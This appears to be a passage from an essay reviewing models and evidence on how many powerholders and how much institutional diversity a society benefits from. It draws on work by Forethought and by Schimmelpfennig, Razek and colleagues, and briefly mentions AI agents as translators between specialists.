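Bargaining brings a second benefit. Suppose each person values a pound spent on some shared moral goal at only a thousandth as much as a pound spent on a personal project. Nobody acting alone would pay for the shared goal. But if more than 1,000 people agree to pay a pound each, each gets more than a pound's worth of value. A larger group can therefore pay for goals that its members care about only slightly. Forethought expects this benefit to keep growing until there are about a million powerholders.

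People may also think better about their values when their equals disagree with them. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having between ten and 100 rulers instead of one, although it might take up to 10,000 people before anyone was likely to develop a rare and important moral idea. Overall, the models suggest between 10,000 and a million powerholders who differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

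The numbers depend heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. People who seized power together would probably be much more alike than strangers, so 10,000 of them might provide far less diversity than the model assumes. Forethought leaves out fairness and the illegitimacy of coups, and its best guess is that the ideal amount of diversity is higher than the models suggest. More diversity could also lead to more conflict.

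The firmest conclusion is that a handful of rulers would be much worse than many thousands. But this is little help in deciding how many kinds of institutions there should be, because even a single ruler could permit many.

Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues have more evidence to draw on in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*. They argue that diversity gives people more ideas to combine but makes it harder for them to understand one another and agree on goals. They borrow the biological idea of "evolvability", a population's ability to adapt when conditions change, but their main argument does not depend on it.

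In their model, people can learn only a limited amount. In a simplified version that shows the trade-off, there are ten subjects, each person has 100 hours to study, and people choose their subjects at random.

| Subjects each person studies | Hours on each subject | Chance that two people share a subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 38% |
| 3 | 33 | 71% |
| 5 | 20 | Over 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

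Generalists can always talk to each other, but none of them knows much. Specializing would let each of them know more, but it would leave most pairs with nothing in common. AI agents could improve this trade-off if they translated reliably between specialists, much as Helbing hoped digital assistants would.

The research that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues review is also mixed. Countries whose residents were born in many places tend to have faster economic growth, while those with more ethnic or linguistic diversity tend to have slower growth. In one forecasting competition, diversity helped large teams but hurt small ones. In a laboratory experiment, separate groups developed their own ways of describing things and performed worse after they merged. A study across 18 industries found that flexible, more diverse organisations did better than those with strong, uniform cultures when markets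 were volatile, but worse when markets were stable.

These studies measure different things, and many show only correlations, but they still give more specific guidance than a comparison with a rainforest. Whether an additional kind of court or school is useful depends on how quickly conditions are changing, how easily people can learn from it, and how hard it is for them to deal with one another under different rules.

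How people are grouped also matters. A country where everybody belongs to several overlapping groups can have the same mix of beliefs as one with a few large, separate blocs. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite evidence that conflict is more common when diversity is moderate and concentrated in such blocs. It is less common in very uniform societies, where people mostly agree, and in very diverse ones, where no group is large enough to dominate. They also describe a model in which separate groups compete more peacefully when resources are plentiful. If AI made people richer but left most of the gains with one bloc, the others might still see themselves as competing for a shrinking share.
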